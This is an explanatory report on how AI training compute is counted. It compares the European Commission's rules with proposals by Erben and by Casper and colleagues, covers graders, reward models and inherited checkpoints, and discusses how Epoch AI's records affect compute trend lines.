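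The omitted ratings may have taken as much compute as the work that was counted. If GPT-4o has 200 billion active parameters, rated twice as many answers as the training used, and processed each answer four times, once for each quality it rated, it would have processed 1.2 billion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The ratings and the counted work are both negligible for Tülu, but leaving out the grader's compute would matter a great deal for the model with the 400-billion-parameter grader.

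Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless a regulator asks for it. Tülu's preference training is far below that limit, and a grader the same size as the main model would also be below it, at about 10% of the total. The large grader is above it, at about 30%. The exemption saves paperwork, but a developer who left out just under 20% could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was 1.1 × 10^25.

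The Tülu project also provides evidence against counting a grader's own training. The institute had several models rate the same 10,000 prompts and answers, then trained a model on each set of ratings. The model trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3 across the tests, compared with 57.2 for Llama 3.1 405B's ratings and 56.6 for Llama 3.1 70B's. The larger Llama grader has nearly six times as many parameters as the smaller one, but using it raised the average by only 0.6 points. Adding each grader's training compute would give the trained models very different totals, although they perform almost equally well.

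### Does the work depend on the model's current state?

Erben and colleagues count work as training compute if its output depends on the model's current state, but such output can still be useful to other developers. Tülu generated some of the rated answers, so those answers and their ratings depended on what the model could do at the time. *Tulu 3* reports that including them gave better results than using only other models' answers. But another developer could also train on this data, and Erben and colleagues class it as reusable.

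This makes it unclear whether to count the compute for running a frozen grader from another company. Erben and colleagues leave out GPT-4o's ratings in the Tülu case, but elsewhere in the study they recommend counting the compute for running frozen preference models. One way to reconcile the two is to count a grader only if it rates answers while the model trains. GPT-4o rated Tülu's answers before training began, while a grader in reinforcement learning rates new attempts at every step. But under that rule, a developer could lower a model's total by grading answers in a few large batches and storing the results, even if the grader used the same amount of compute.

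Counting all the grading that a developer runs or pays for to train the model, as with rollouts, would be simpler. The European Commission's general rule seems to lead to the same answer. The exemption for public synthetic data might still cover Tülu's ratings, because the Allen Institute publishes its data. A developer who pays for an outside grader may not know the grader's size. In its consultation draft, the Commission's AI Office (2025) allowed reasonable estimates for synthetic data from outside models, and the same approach would work for grades.

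#### Reward models and value functions that keep learning

A frozen reward model can become less reliable as the main model improves, because the new answers no longer resemble the ones it learned from. Developers can address this by continuing to train the reward model on the main model's latest answers. Erben and colleagues would then count the compute used both to train and to run the reward model. Their example is generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Each network's training depends on the current state of the other.

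The European Commission excludes the compute used to train these models and makes no exception for those that learn alongside the main model. Suppose a model and its value function each have 100 billion active parameters. The model generates 3 trillion rollout tokens, the value function makes predictions for all of them, and both then train on them once. The table gives the compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold appears as 10.

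| Work | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the main model | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Generating rollouts | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Training the main model on them | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Running the value function | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Training the value function | 1.8 | 0 |
| Total | 10.8 | 9.0 |

The model exceeds the threshold under the first rule but not under the second. A developer can also avoid the question by comparing each rollout's score with the average score for the same problem, which requires no value function.

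The European exclusion wasn't in the consultation draft. The AI Office proposed to count all work "directly feeding into" training, and it listed reinforcement learning from human feedback as part of training. That method normally uses a reward model, so training the reward model would probably have counted under that wording.

The final wording is also unclear about value functions that share most of their weights with the main model. The European Commission wants developers to count everything that directly updates the model, but it also lets them leave out the training of value functions. Counting the training seems more reasonable in this case, because it changes the weights that the developer releases.

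### Encoders that become part of the model

An image encoder may start as a separate model, but if the developer joins it to a language model, its weights become part of the released product. Erben and colleagues would add its training compute to the language model's, as would the European Commission under its rule on pre-existing weights. The exclusion for auxiliary models shouldn't apply, since users of the finished model also run the encoder.

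The amounts are usually small. Training a billion-parameter encoder on 10 billion images, at 256 tokens per image, takes about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developer then freezes the encoder and trains the language model on a billion images, running the encoder takes much less, about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. A frozen encoder takes two operations per parameter for each token, rather than the four typical of frozen parameters, because it comes before all the weights still being trained and the backward pass can stop before reaching it.

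Casper and colleagues would leave out the compute used to train the encoder if the developer had downloaded the encoder for free. The European rule has no such exemption, so a developer would have to find or estimate the compute used to train someone else's encoder.

An encoder whose weights don't become part of the trained model is an ordinary auxiliary model. For *It's All Training*, Pleias used one to find Wikipedia paragraphs related to each source passage, then gave both to the model that wrote the training examples. Pleias also used an outside classifier to compare the quality of its finished dataset with others. That comparison was diagnostic, so it wouldn't count under the European rules. If Pleias had used the classifier to choose the training text, it would have been a data filter.

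### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier that screens users' conversations does not help train the main model, so the compute used to train and run it does not count toward the main model's total. Running it can take a very large amount of compute. For example, running a 5-billion-parameter classifier on 10^15 tokens would take 10^25 FLOP, which equals the European threshold.

If the developer also uses the classifier to remove harmful text from the training data, it becomes a data filter. Casper and colleagues would still exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering out child sexual abuse material or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that regulators could audit.

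Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques, because they are often hard to separate from techniques that improve capabilities. For example, GPT-4o rated Tülu's answers for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. A developer might describe the first two ratings as safety work and the other two as capabilities work, but the institute averaged all four into a single score.

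## Does a model carry the compute of the checkpoints it was built from?

A reward model or data filter helps with training and then drops out. An earlier checkpoint is different, because its weights are the new model's starting point and much of what they learned is still there in the finished product. Developers reuse weights in several ways:

| Method | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Trains the same weights on more text, often in one subject such as code |
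| New post-training | Returns to an old base and repeats the later stages with better data or methods |
| Upcycling | Copies layers of a dense model (one without separate experts) to start a mixture-of-experts model |
| Pruning | Removes less useful weights, then trains the rest to recover |
| Enlarging | Adds layers or experts to a trained model, then trains the result |
| Merging | Averages or otherwise combines the weights of several trained models |

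A student that only imitates a teacher's outputs isn't on this list, because it shares no weights with the teacher.

Projects often combine methods. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI code editor company Cursor continued pretraining a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Partway through, Cursor added layers that predict several tokens at once so that the finished model would run faster.

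If a model changes size during training, 6ND is accurate only when applied to each stage separately, using the model's size during that stage. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, removes half the parameters, and trains the rest on another 500 billion tokens. The two stages take 9 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 9.2 × 10^24 in total. The first stage counts in full because the remaining weights were trained together with the ones that were removed. Using the final size for all 15.5 trillion tokens would give only 4.7 × 10^24. For a model that grew during training, using the final size would give too high a figure.

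### Incremental and lineage totals

The compute that went into the earlier weights is called lineage compute. An incremental total leaves it out and counts only the work since the starting checkpoint. A lineage total includes it:

lineage total = incremental total + lineage total of the starting checkpoint

If the starting checkpoint had a base of its own, the same rule applies again, and so on back to random weights.

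Suppose a developer uses 20 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a base model and builds three releases on it. Release A gets 2 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training. For release B, the developer returns to the base model and uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP on better post-training. For release C, it continues pretraining the base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP on post-training. The table gives the totals in units of 10^24 FLOP.

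| Rule | Release A | Release B | Release C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 2 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| Lineage | 22 | 24 | 31 | 77 |
| Base assigned to the first release | 22 | 4 | 11 | 37 |

The chips performed 37 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Adding up the lineage totals counts the base three times, and adding up the incremental totals leaves it out. Assigning the base to the first release gives the right sum, but then B appears to have taken less than a fifth as much compute as A, even though B has the same base and more post-training.

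The rules also give different figures for growth. From A to C, the incremental total rises by a factor of 5.5 and the lineage total by a factor of only 1.4. Both figures are correct, but the incremental total measures how much new work the developer did, while the lineage total measures how much training the weights have had.

### When upcycling saves compute

Upcycling is the best-studied test of whether old weights are worth reusing. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trace the method to a 2022 paper by Komatsuzaki and colleagues. Each layer of a dense language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part. To turn the model into one with eight experts, the developer makes eight copies of each feed-forward part and one copy of everything else, then adds a router with random weights to choose the experts for each token.

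At first all eight experts are identical, so the router's choices make no difference and the new model predicts exactly as well as the old one. It isn't eight times as large, because the attention parts aren't duplicated. In the design that Liew and colleagues used, it has 6.25 times as many parameters in total, and 1.75 times as many active ones if each token goes to two experts. If a developer trains a dense model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, then upcycles it and trains on 4 billion more, the lineage total is:

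6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) + 6 × (1.75 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP

About a quarter of that is new. The original training counts once, however many copies of the layers the developer makes.

A variant splits the feed-forward part before copying it. Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software, supports this for models with many small experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives an example where the developer cuts the part in half, copies each half, and sets up the router to send every token to one copy of each half. The new model's output again starts out the same as the dense model's.

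Identical experts are a good start but hard to train apart. Liew and colleagues trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them at various points, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

L is the upcycled model's loss, D₁ is the number of tokens the dense model trained on, and D₂ is the number the upcycled model trained on afterwards. The other symbols are constants. Training the dense model on more tokens lowers the upcycled model's starting loss, but the loss then falls more slowly, an effect represented by the term α₃ log D₁. Liew and colleagues suggest this happens because the copied weights are already close to the best values for a dense model, which makes it hard for the experts to specialise. In one set of experiments, with eight experts and two active, leaving out the α₃ log D₁ term roughly tripled the prediction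 error.

They also estimated how many new tokens a developer can train on before starting from scratch becomes the better choice. The threshold is about 4 billion tokens for a dense model with a billion parameters and over 20 billion for one with 100 million, so upcycling becomes less useful as models grow. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so the formula would rule out upcycling for nearly all of them, but applying it to them is a long extrapolation from models this small.

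Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains why its developers trained from scratch. They cite an earlier test that compared a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch with one upcycled from a 1-billion-parameter dense model that had been trained on 2 trillion tokens. They concluded that starting from a dense checkpoint wasn't a compelling advantage for a long run, but might be for a short one if a suitable checkpoint already existed.

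*Marco-MoE* (2026), however, reports that upcycling made pretraining significantly faster. The developers copied the experts from the dense model, then reset some of each expert's weights to random values so that the experts could diverge. The model's lineage total still includes all of the dense model's training, even though the reset erased part of what the dense model had learned.

### Are inherited operations worth as much as new ones?

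Liew and colleagues found that α₁ and α₂ are close, with α₂ slightly larger, so increasing the old or the new tokens by the same percentage lowers the loss by similar amounts. If the dense model trained on 200 billion tokens and the upcycled one has trained on 2 billion, 1% means 2 billion old tokens or 20 million new ones. Ignoring the small interaction term, an extra new token therefore lowers the loss about a hundred times as much as an extra old one. A lineage total gives the new token only 1.75 times the weight, because it counts only the compute each token takes.

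One way to value inherited compute would be to train an equally good model from scratch and see how much more new compute that takes. If a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of inherited compute and 2 × 10^24 of new compute matched one that took 4 × 10^24 from scratch, reusing the old weights would have saved 2 × 10^24, or 40% of the inherited compute. Beyond the threshold that Liew and colleagues estimated, it would save nothing. This test is impractical at frontier scale because it requires the training run that the developer reused old weights to avoid.

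Inherited compute can also lose value because the base learned from worse data, or learned things the new model doesn't need. A coding model gets little from its base's knowledge of cooking, for example. New training on an old base can still be productive. Cursor continued pretraining a small Qwen model at three levels of compute, then gave each version identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss after pretraining earned higher rewards. The experiment didn't include a model trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the base contributed.

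These results support reporting inherited and new compute separately. Two models with the same total compute across their lineages can differ greatly if one received most of its training years ago, as a small dense model, and the other received most of its training last month.

### DeepSeek from V3-Base to V3.2

The weights of DeepSeek's releases form a tree rather than a sequence, with V3-Base, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at the root. R1 branches off from V3-Base and adds 41,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP at 10% utilisation. Its lineage total, which includes V3-Base, is therefore roughly 150 times its incremental total.

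V3.2 also descends from V3-Base, but not through R1. DeepSeek continued pretraining V3-Base on longer texts to make V3.1, then continued from V3.1's base to make V3.2. V3.2's lineage therefore doesn't include R1's training, even though R1 came out earlier. Counting it would cause a small error here, but the error could be large if the side branch had taken as much compute as the base.

V3.2's post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining and at least six times as much as R1's own training. The two models' lineage totals are much closer because the same pretraining run makes up most of both.

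### How much of Composer came from Kimi?

Cursor's Composer models are unusual because most of their compute reportedly came from training done after the base model was built. Composer 2, released in March 2026, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued pretraining it on data that was mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

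Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi after users found references to Kimi. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*.

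The Decoder's version is hard to believe if taken literally. The base and Composer 2 have about the same number of active parameters, so Cursor would have had to continue pretraining on three times as many tokens as Moonshot had used. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, Cursor would have needed 90 trillion, most of them code.

eWeek's version is more plausible, but it doesn't specify a unit. With 30 trillion tokens, pretraining the base would have taken about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor's own work would have taken three times that, or 1.7 × 10^25. By the 8N formula, that is enough for 68 trillion tokens of rollouts. Attention over very long rollouts would reduce the number, but Robinson may also have meant chip-hours or money, which give reinforcement learning a larger share.

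Composer 2.5 followed in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that it started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, not from Composer 2 itself. Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to its own training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. AI Insight Log's blog post *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart that splits the other 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If that is right, K2.5 was itself built on K2, and counting only K2.5's own training would halve the inherited share to 7.5%.

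If both of Cursor's percentages use the same unit, its own work grew from 3 to 5.7 times the base's compute, or by about 90%, and the lineage total grew from 4 to 6.7 times, or by about 67%. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. Because that model doesn't start from an earlier checkpoint, its incremental and lineage totals will be the same.

### The one-third test for outside modifiers

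Under the European rules, a company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for the result. The European Commission treats the company as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission reasons that a modification this large significantly changes the model's abilities or risks.

The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would have allowed far more retraining of small models than of large ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

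A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it has to use a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't. The substitute is nearly always lower than the real threshold, which is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the real threshold is 1.9 × 10^24, almost 60 times the substitute, so a modifier has good reason to find out the original model's compute.

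The new provider has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the new provider takes on the heavier duties. The Commission thinks few modifications currently meet the test, and its FAQ describes such cases as exceptional.

Composer 2 would probably be one of them, if a coding specialist counts as a general-purpose model. If the figures are in FLOP, Cursor's training used three times the compute of the original model, or nine times the threshold of one third. If they are in chip-hours, and all the new training was reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, compared with 23% for pretraining, the ratio to the original compute falls to 1.3. Even at 3% utilisation, it would be 0.39, still just above the threshold.

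The test can miss a model whose total training compute, including that of the model it was built from, exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to someone else's model that took 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the added compute is only 22% of the original, so the company doesn't become a provider under the test. If the original developer had done the same work, it would have had to notify the Commission.

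Small modifications can also accumulate. If five companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the version they receive, the final model has 3.7 times the original compute, though no company has passed the one-third threshold. The guidelines don't address such chains, so the Commission might compare each modification with the first model instead of the version received.

The test doesn't apply to a developer's own later versions, which belong to the same model. The consultation draft would have allowed a developer's own modification to create a new model, according to Orrick. The final guidelines don't specify whether the compute of parallel branches is added together. If a developer builds three versions from a base of 7 × 10^24 FLOP and each adds 1.2 × 10^24, every version has a lineage total of 8.2 × 10^24. But if all three are one model, its total could be 10.6 × 10^24, which is above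 the threshold.

### Open bases

Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for freely available models, which matters more for weights than for teachers' outputs. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Llama 3.1 405B with comparatively little reinforcement learning, so the exemption would remove nearly all of that model's lineage total.

Casper and colleagues would still count a developer's own recent releases, so publishing a base model just before finishing its training wouldn't lower the total. They would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so partners couldn't split a model's training between them by openly publishing a checkpoint. They point to another approach in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which set a separate threshold for further training of a model it already covered.

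It is unclear whether Kimi K2.5 would qualify as free. Anyone can download the weights, but Willison (2026) quotes a statement by Moonshot that Cursor used the model through Fireworks, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Casper and colleagues also want to count what a developer obtains through purchases and partnerships.

Counting the base model's compute could put Composer 2 over the European threshold. If Robinson's quarter refers to chip-hours, the utilisation figures of 10% and 23% imply that Cursor's own training used about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 5.8 × 10^24 for the base model brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines have no exemption for open weights, so the combined figure would apply if Cursor were the provider.

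### Models with several ancestors

When a developer combines several models, the Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that went into the result. It doesn't mention models that were built from the same base. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and adding the training unique to each model. For example, a developer might average the checkpoints from steps 100,000, 110,000 and 120,000 of one run to get a more reliable model. The run took 120,000 steps, but adding the three checkpoints' totals would give 330,000 because it counts the shared steps more than once.

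When existing models are combined into a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would instead count only the training compute of the component that used the most, because they expect the combination to draw on existing abilities more than it creates new ones. A model built from ten components that each took 10^25 FLOP to train would count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26.

The two rules can give different totals for the same checkpoints. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains four specialist models from it with another 10^24 FLOP each. The table gives the totals before any further training, in units of 10^24 FLOP, and assumes the Commission would count the shared base once.

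| How the developer combines the specialists | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Averages their weights | 12 | 12 |
| Uses them as experts in a larger model | 12 | 9 |

Under the rules from Erben and colleagues, a model made by averaging the specialists has a compute count above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model that keeps them all as separate experts falls below the threshold, even though it retains more of what the specialists learned.

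Erben and colleagues recognise that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They chose the rule for practicality and have seen no sign of widespread abuse, but would reconsider it if developers began to exploit it. A model made by combining ten unrelated models that each took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train would count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP under their rule and 9 × 10^25 under the Commission's.

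## What do model databases record, and how does that shape trend lines?

Published growth rates for AI compute are calculated from lists of models, so they depend on what the compilers counted for each model. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set the pattern in 2018 with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They measured the compute used to train a single model because they expected it to track the power of the best models more closely than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre would. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. According to a footnote quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, they counted every operation equally, whatever its precision, and ignored ensembles, in which a developer combines several models.

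### How much one model can change a trend

Amodei and Hernandez sometimes counted more than one model's training. Their figure for Google's Neural Architecture Search covers all 12,800 small networks that software trained to find a good design. A rule that excludes experiments would leave out nearly all of that compute. For Google's translation system, they multiplied an estimate based on chip-time by about 32 to allow for the production model's much larger dataset.

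AlphaGo Zero has the largest effect on the trend. Amodei and Hernandez put its compute at 300,000 times that of AlexNet, a 2012 image model that took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which makes about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This total must include the search the program ran while playing against itself. Learning took only about 10^11 FLOP per move, so without the search the program would have had to learn from 1.5 trillion moves to reach that total.

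Counting only the learning would divide AlphaGo Zero's compute by about 540. The doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which are five years apart, would then be 6.6 months instead of 3.3. A line fitted to all the models would change less.

Whether AlphaGo Zero's search counts also affects whether compute growth seems to have stalled after 2017. Epoch AI's 2022 study cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who argued that growth had stalled, since GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the search didn't count, GPT-3 would have taken about 800 times as much. Another model would then have been the largest of 2017, so the increase between the largest models of 2017 and 2020 would be smaller than that, but growth would probably no longer look stalled.

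Epoch AI followed OpenAI's approach to counting in that study, but applied it to 123 models and found slower growth:

| Study and models | Period | Number of models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | About 15 | 3.4 months | 12 times |
| Epoch AI, all models | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Epoch AI, ordinary models | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
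| Epoch AI, very large models | Late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to the choice of models. In late 2015, large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models. A single trend line that starts among ordinary models and ends among the very large ones rises steeply, even if compute is growing more slowly within each group. Epoch AI fitted separate lines for the two groups, but its researchers decided by intuition which models were very large and afterwards found a statistical threshold that matched. The very large group contains so few models that its slower growth could be noise.

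### What Epoch AI records now

Bachler (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that most points on Our World in Data's chart of training compute are indirect estimates by Epoch AI. The rules behind those estimates therefore affect many people who never look at Epoch's database.

Epoch AI's documentation defines a model's training compute as the total, including pretraining and any pretrained base models used as components. Fine-tuning compute also has its own column. Epoch AI classes training as fine-tuning if the model's authors describe it that way, or if they clearly trained an already pretrained model in a separate phase. For some older models, it records integer operations instead of floating-point ones.

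The documentation doesn't make clear whether the total includes the compute in the fine-tuning column. In the essay with writers from Google DeepMind, however, Epoch AI says it adds pretraining and post-training compute and excludes supporting work such as synthetic data generation. The two descriptions agree if the fine-tuning column repeats part of the total. A model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 5 × 10^23 of post-training would then have a total of 5.5 × 10^24, and adding the fine-tuning column to that total would count the post-training twice.

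The table applies this reading to three models from earlier sections. The figures are calculations from the rules, not entries from the database.

| Model | Total | Part that is fine-tuning | Main work left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^22 | Training R1-Zero |
| The 10-billion-parameter student, a distilled model | 3 × 10^23 | None | 6.5 × 10^25 for training and running the teacher |
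| Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 | Cursor's experiments |

The Composer 2 figures assume that the base model's reported share of the compute, one quarter, is a share of chip-hours. Leaving out fine-tuning would cut Composer 2's total by more than half, to 5.8 × 10^24, but would barely change R1's. Whether a total included fine-tuning didn't matter much when fine-tuning took about 1% of a model's compute.

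It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning compute includes generating the model's attempts. Epoch AI's estimate for Phi-4-reasoning used 6N operations per token, which covers only the learning step, whereas Erdil's estimate for R1 is close to the 8N that covers both generation and learning. Epoch AI attaches notes with supporting evidence to its records, so users can look for the method behind a figure.

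#### What the confidence labels cover

Epoch AI labels each record with a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The label describes the most uncertain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a record can be labeled "Speculative" if the developer reports its compute exactly but Epoch AI has to guess the dataset size. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have had these meanings only since June 2024, so a study that used an older copy of the database may have relied on different definitions.

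The intervals don't cover disagreement about what to count. Epoch AI could be confident that training the 10-billion-parameter student took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Including the teacher would make the figure over 200 times as high, far outside even the "Speculative" range.

#### Estimating compute from test scores

When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and then finds the compute that matches the model's scores.

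Estimating a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores works only if the model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. If the curve came only from models without reasoning training, the estimate for a reasoning model could be about ten times too high. Epoch AI can reduce the error by restricting the curve to models of similar efficiency. It also advises against using these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, since they already assume a relationship between the two.

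### Which models are on the line

A trend study uses only part of the database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out what makes a model "notable", such as more than 5,000 citations or a high training cost. Epoch AI's *Overview* defines "frontier" models as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out, so the rule for counting compute also affects which models qualify. A model with modest pretraining and a lot of unrecorded reinforcement learning could miss the top ten.

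Trend studies usually exclude separately fine-tuned versions of existing models. In a January 2025 comparison of Chinese models with others, Epoch AI removed them to avoid counting the same compute twice. Its example was Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's PaLM. If base models' compute is included, Med-PaLM's total contains all of PaLM's, so the same pretraining run would appear on the chart twice, the second time at a later date.

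Suppose three base models come out a year apart, each trained with four times the compute of the one before. Two fine-tuned versions of the third follow, six months and a year after it, each adding almost nothing to its compute total. A line fitted to the three base models shows compute growing 4 times a year. Including the fine-tuned versions lowers the fitted rate to about 2.7 times a year, even though the base models are the same.

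Dropping fine-tuned models from the data made sense when fine-tuning added little compute. The same rule might exclude Composer 2, even though Cursor's own training reportedly took more compute than the training of its base model, Kimi K2.5. Including Composer 2 would count Moonshot's pretraining twice if Kimi K2.5 was also in the data. A researcher could avoid both problems by plotting new compute separately from inherited compute, if the records distinguish the two.

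Statistical choices also change the result. Epoch AI found that training compute outside China grew 4.8 times a year among the top ten models, but 4.2 times when it used only the largest model at each point in time. Allowing the trend to change over shorter periods gave 4.4. The study excluded AlphaGo Zero and a related program as outliers, so counting the compute they used for search would not have changed these figures. Adding estimates based on test scores for 11 models of particular interest, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed the results.

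The models trained with the most compute aren't always the best ones. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 5 times a year, or about 56-fold in total. A chart of the largest runs and a chart of the best models would therefore show very different growth, even if every model's compute were counted the same way.

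#### Models with no figure at all

Epoch AI's public database explorer, *AI models*, plots a model's compute only if an estimate exists. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart because they have no estimate, and that most of the missing models are frontier models. Almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate.

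These gaps come at the end of the trend line, where each point strongly affects the slope. Recent growth is faster than it looks if the missing models took more compute than the ones on the chart, but it may be slower if companies have been making better models with modest amounts of compute.

### How a growing omission changes the growth rate

Omitting a constant share of every model's compute makes the trend line too low but doesn't change its slope. The slope changes if the omitted share changes over time. For example, if developers publish a model's size and dataset but nothing about reinforcement learning, a 6ND estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses a larger share of the total as developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

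Suppose recorded pretraining grows 4 times a year while uncounted post-training rises from 1% to 50% of the final run over two years. With pretraining at 1 unit to begin with:

| Part of the final run | Start | After two years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, recorded | 1 | 16 | 4 times |
| Post-training, not recorded | 0.01 | 16 | About 40 times |
| Whole run | 1.01 | 32 | 5.6 times |

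The record shows a 16-fold increase over the two years, when the real one was about 32-fold. The true doubling time is 4.8 months, compared with 6 months in the record. In general:

true growth per year = recorded growth per year × ((1 − s₀) ÷ (1 − s₁))^(1/T)

Here s₀ is the omitted share at the start, s₁ is the share at the end, and T is the number of years. If post-training had risen only from 1% to 10%, true growth would have been 4.2 times a year, so the omission would hardly have mattered. If post-training's share had reached 50% after two years and stayed there, recorded and true growth would match again from then on, but the record would still show only half of each model's compute.

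Mixing conventions can also make growth look faster than it is. Suppose total training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and half of it is always post-training. If the older records cover only pretraining and those from two years later cover everything, the database will show growth by a factor of 5.7 each year. This could happen without any change to Epoch AI's rules if developers began to publish more about post-training.

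The bias matters because people use the growth rate to work out how much of AI's progress comes from compute and how much from better methods. Bachler explains that compute depends on chip factories and power plants, which take years to build, while know-how faces no such limits. Suppose models improve as fast as they would if methods stayed the same and compute grew 20-fold a year. If compute grew 4-fold, better methods account for the remaining factor of 5. If it grew 5.6-fold, they account for only 3.6. Omitting post-training lowers the measured growth in compute, which makes researchers look more productive than they were and progress look less dependent on chips.

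Leaving out post-training can also hide what made a model better. Kaplan published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of a capabilities index. If all three shared one pretrained base, a database limited to pretraining would list the same compute for all three. Radar Digital (2026) cautions in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that Anthropic used varying test settings, so small score differences may mean little.

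### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Earlier generations of GPT each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely used less than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI hasn't published either figure.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for additional compute. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute did, and took far less compute. For example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. These are round numbers, not an estimate for GPT-5. Epoch AI guesses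 that GPT-4.5 cost a little less than the roughly $500 million it thinks Grok 4 cost.

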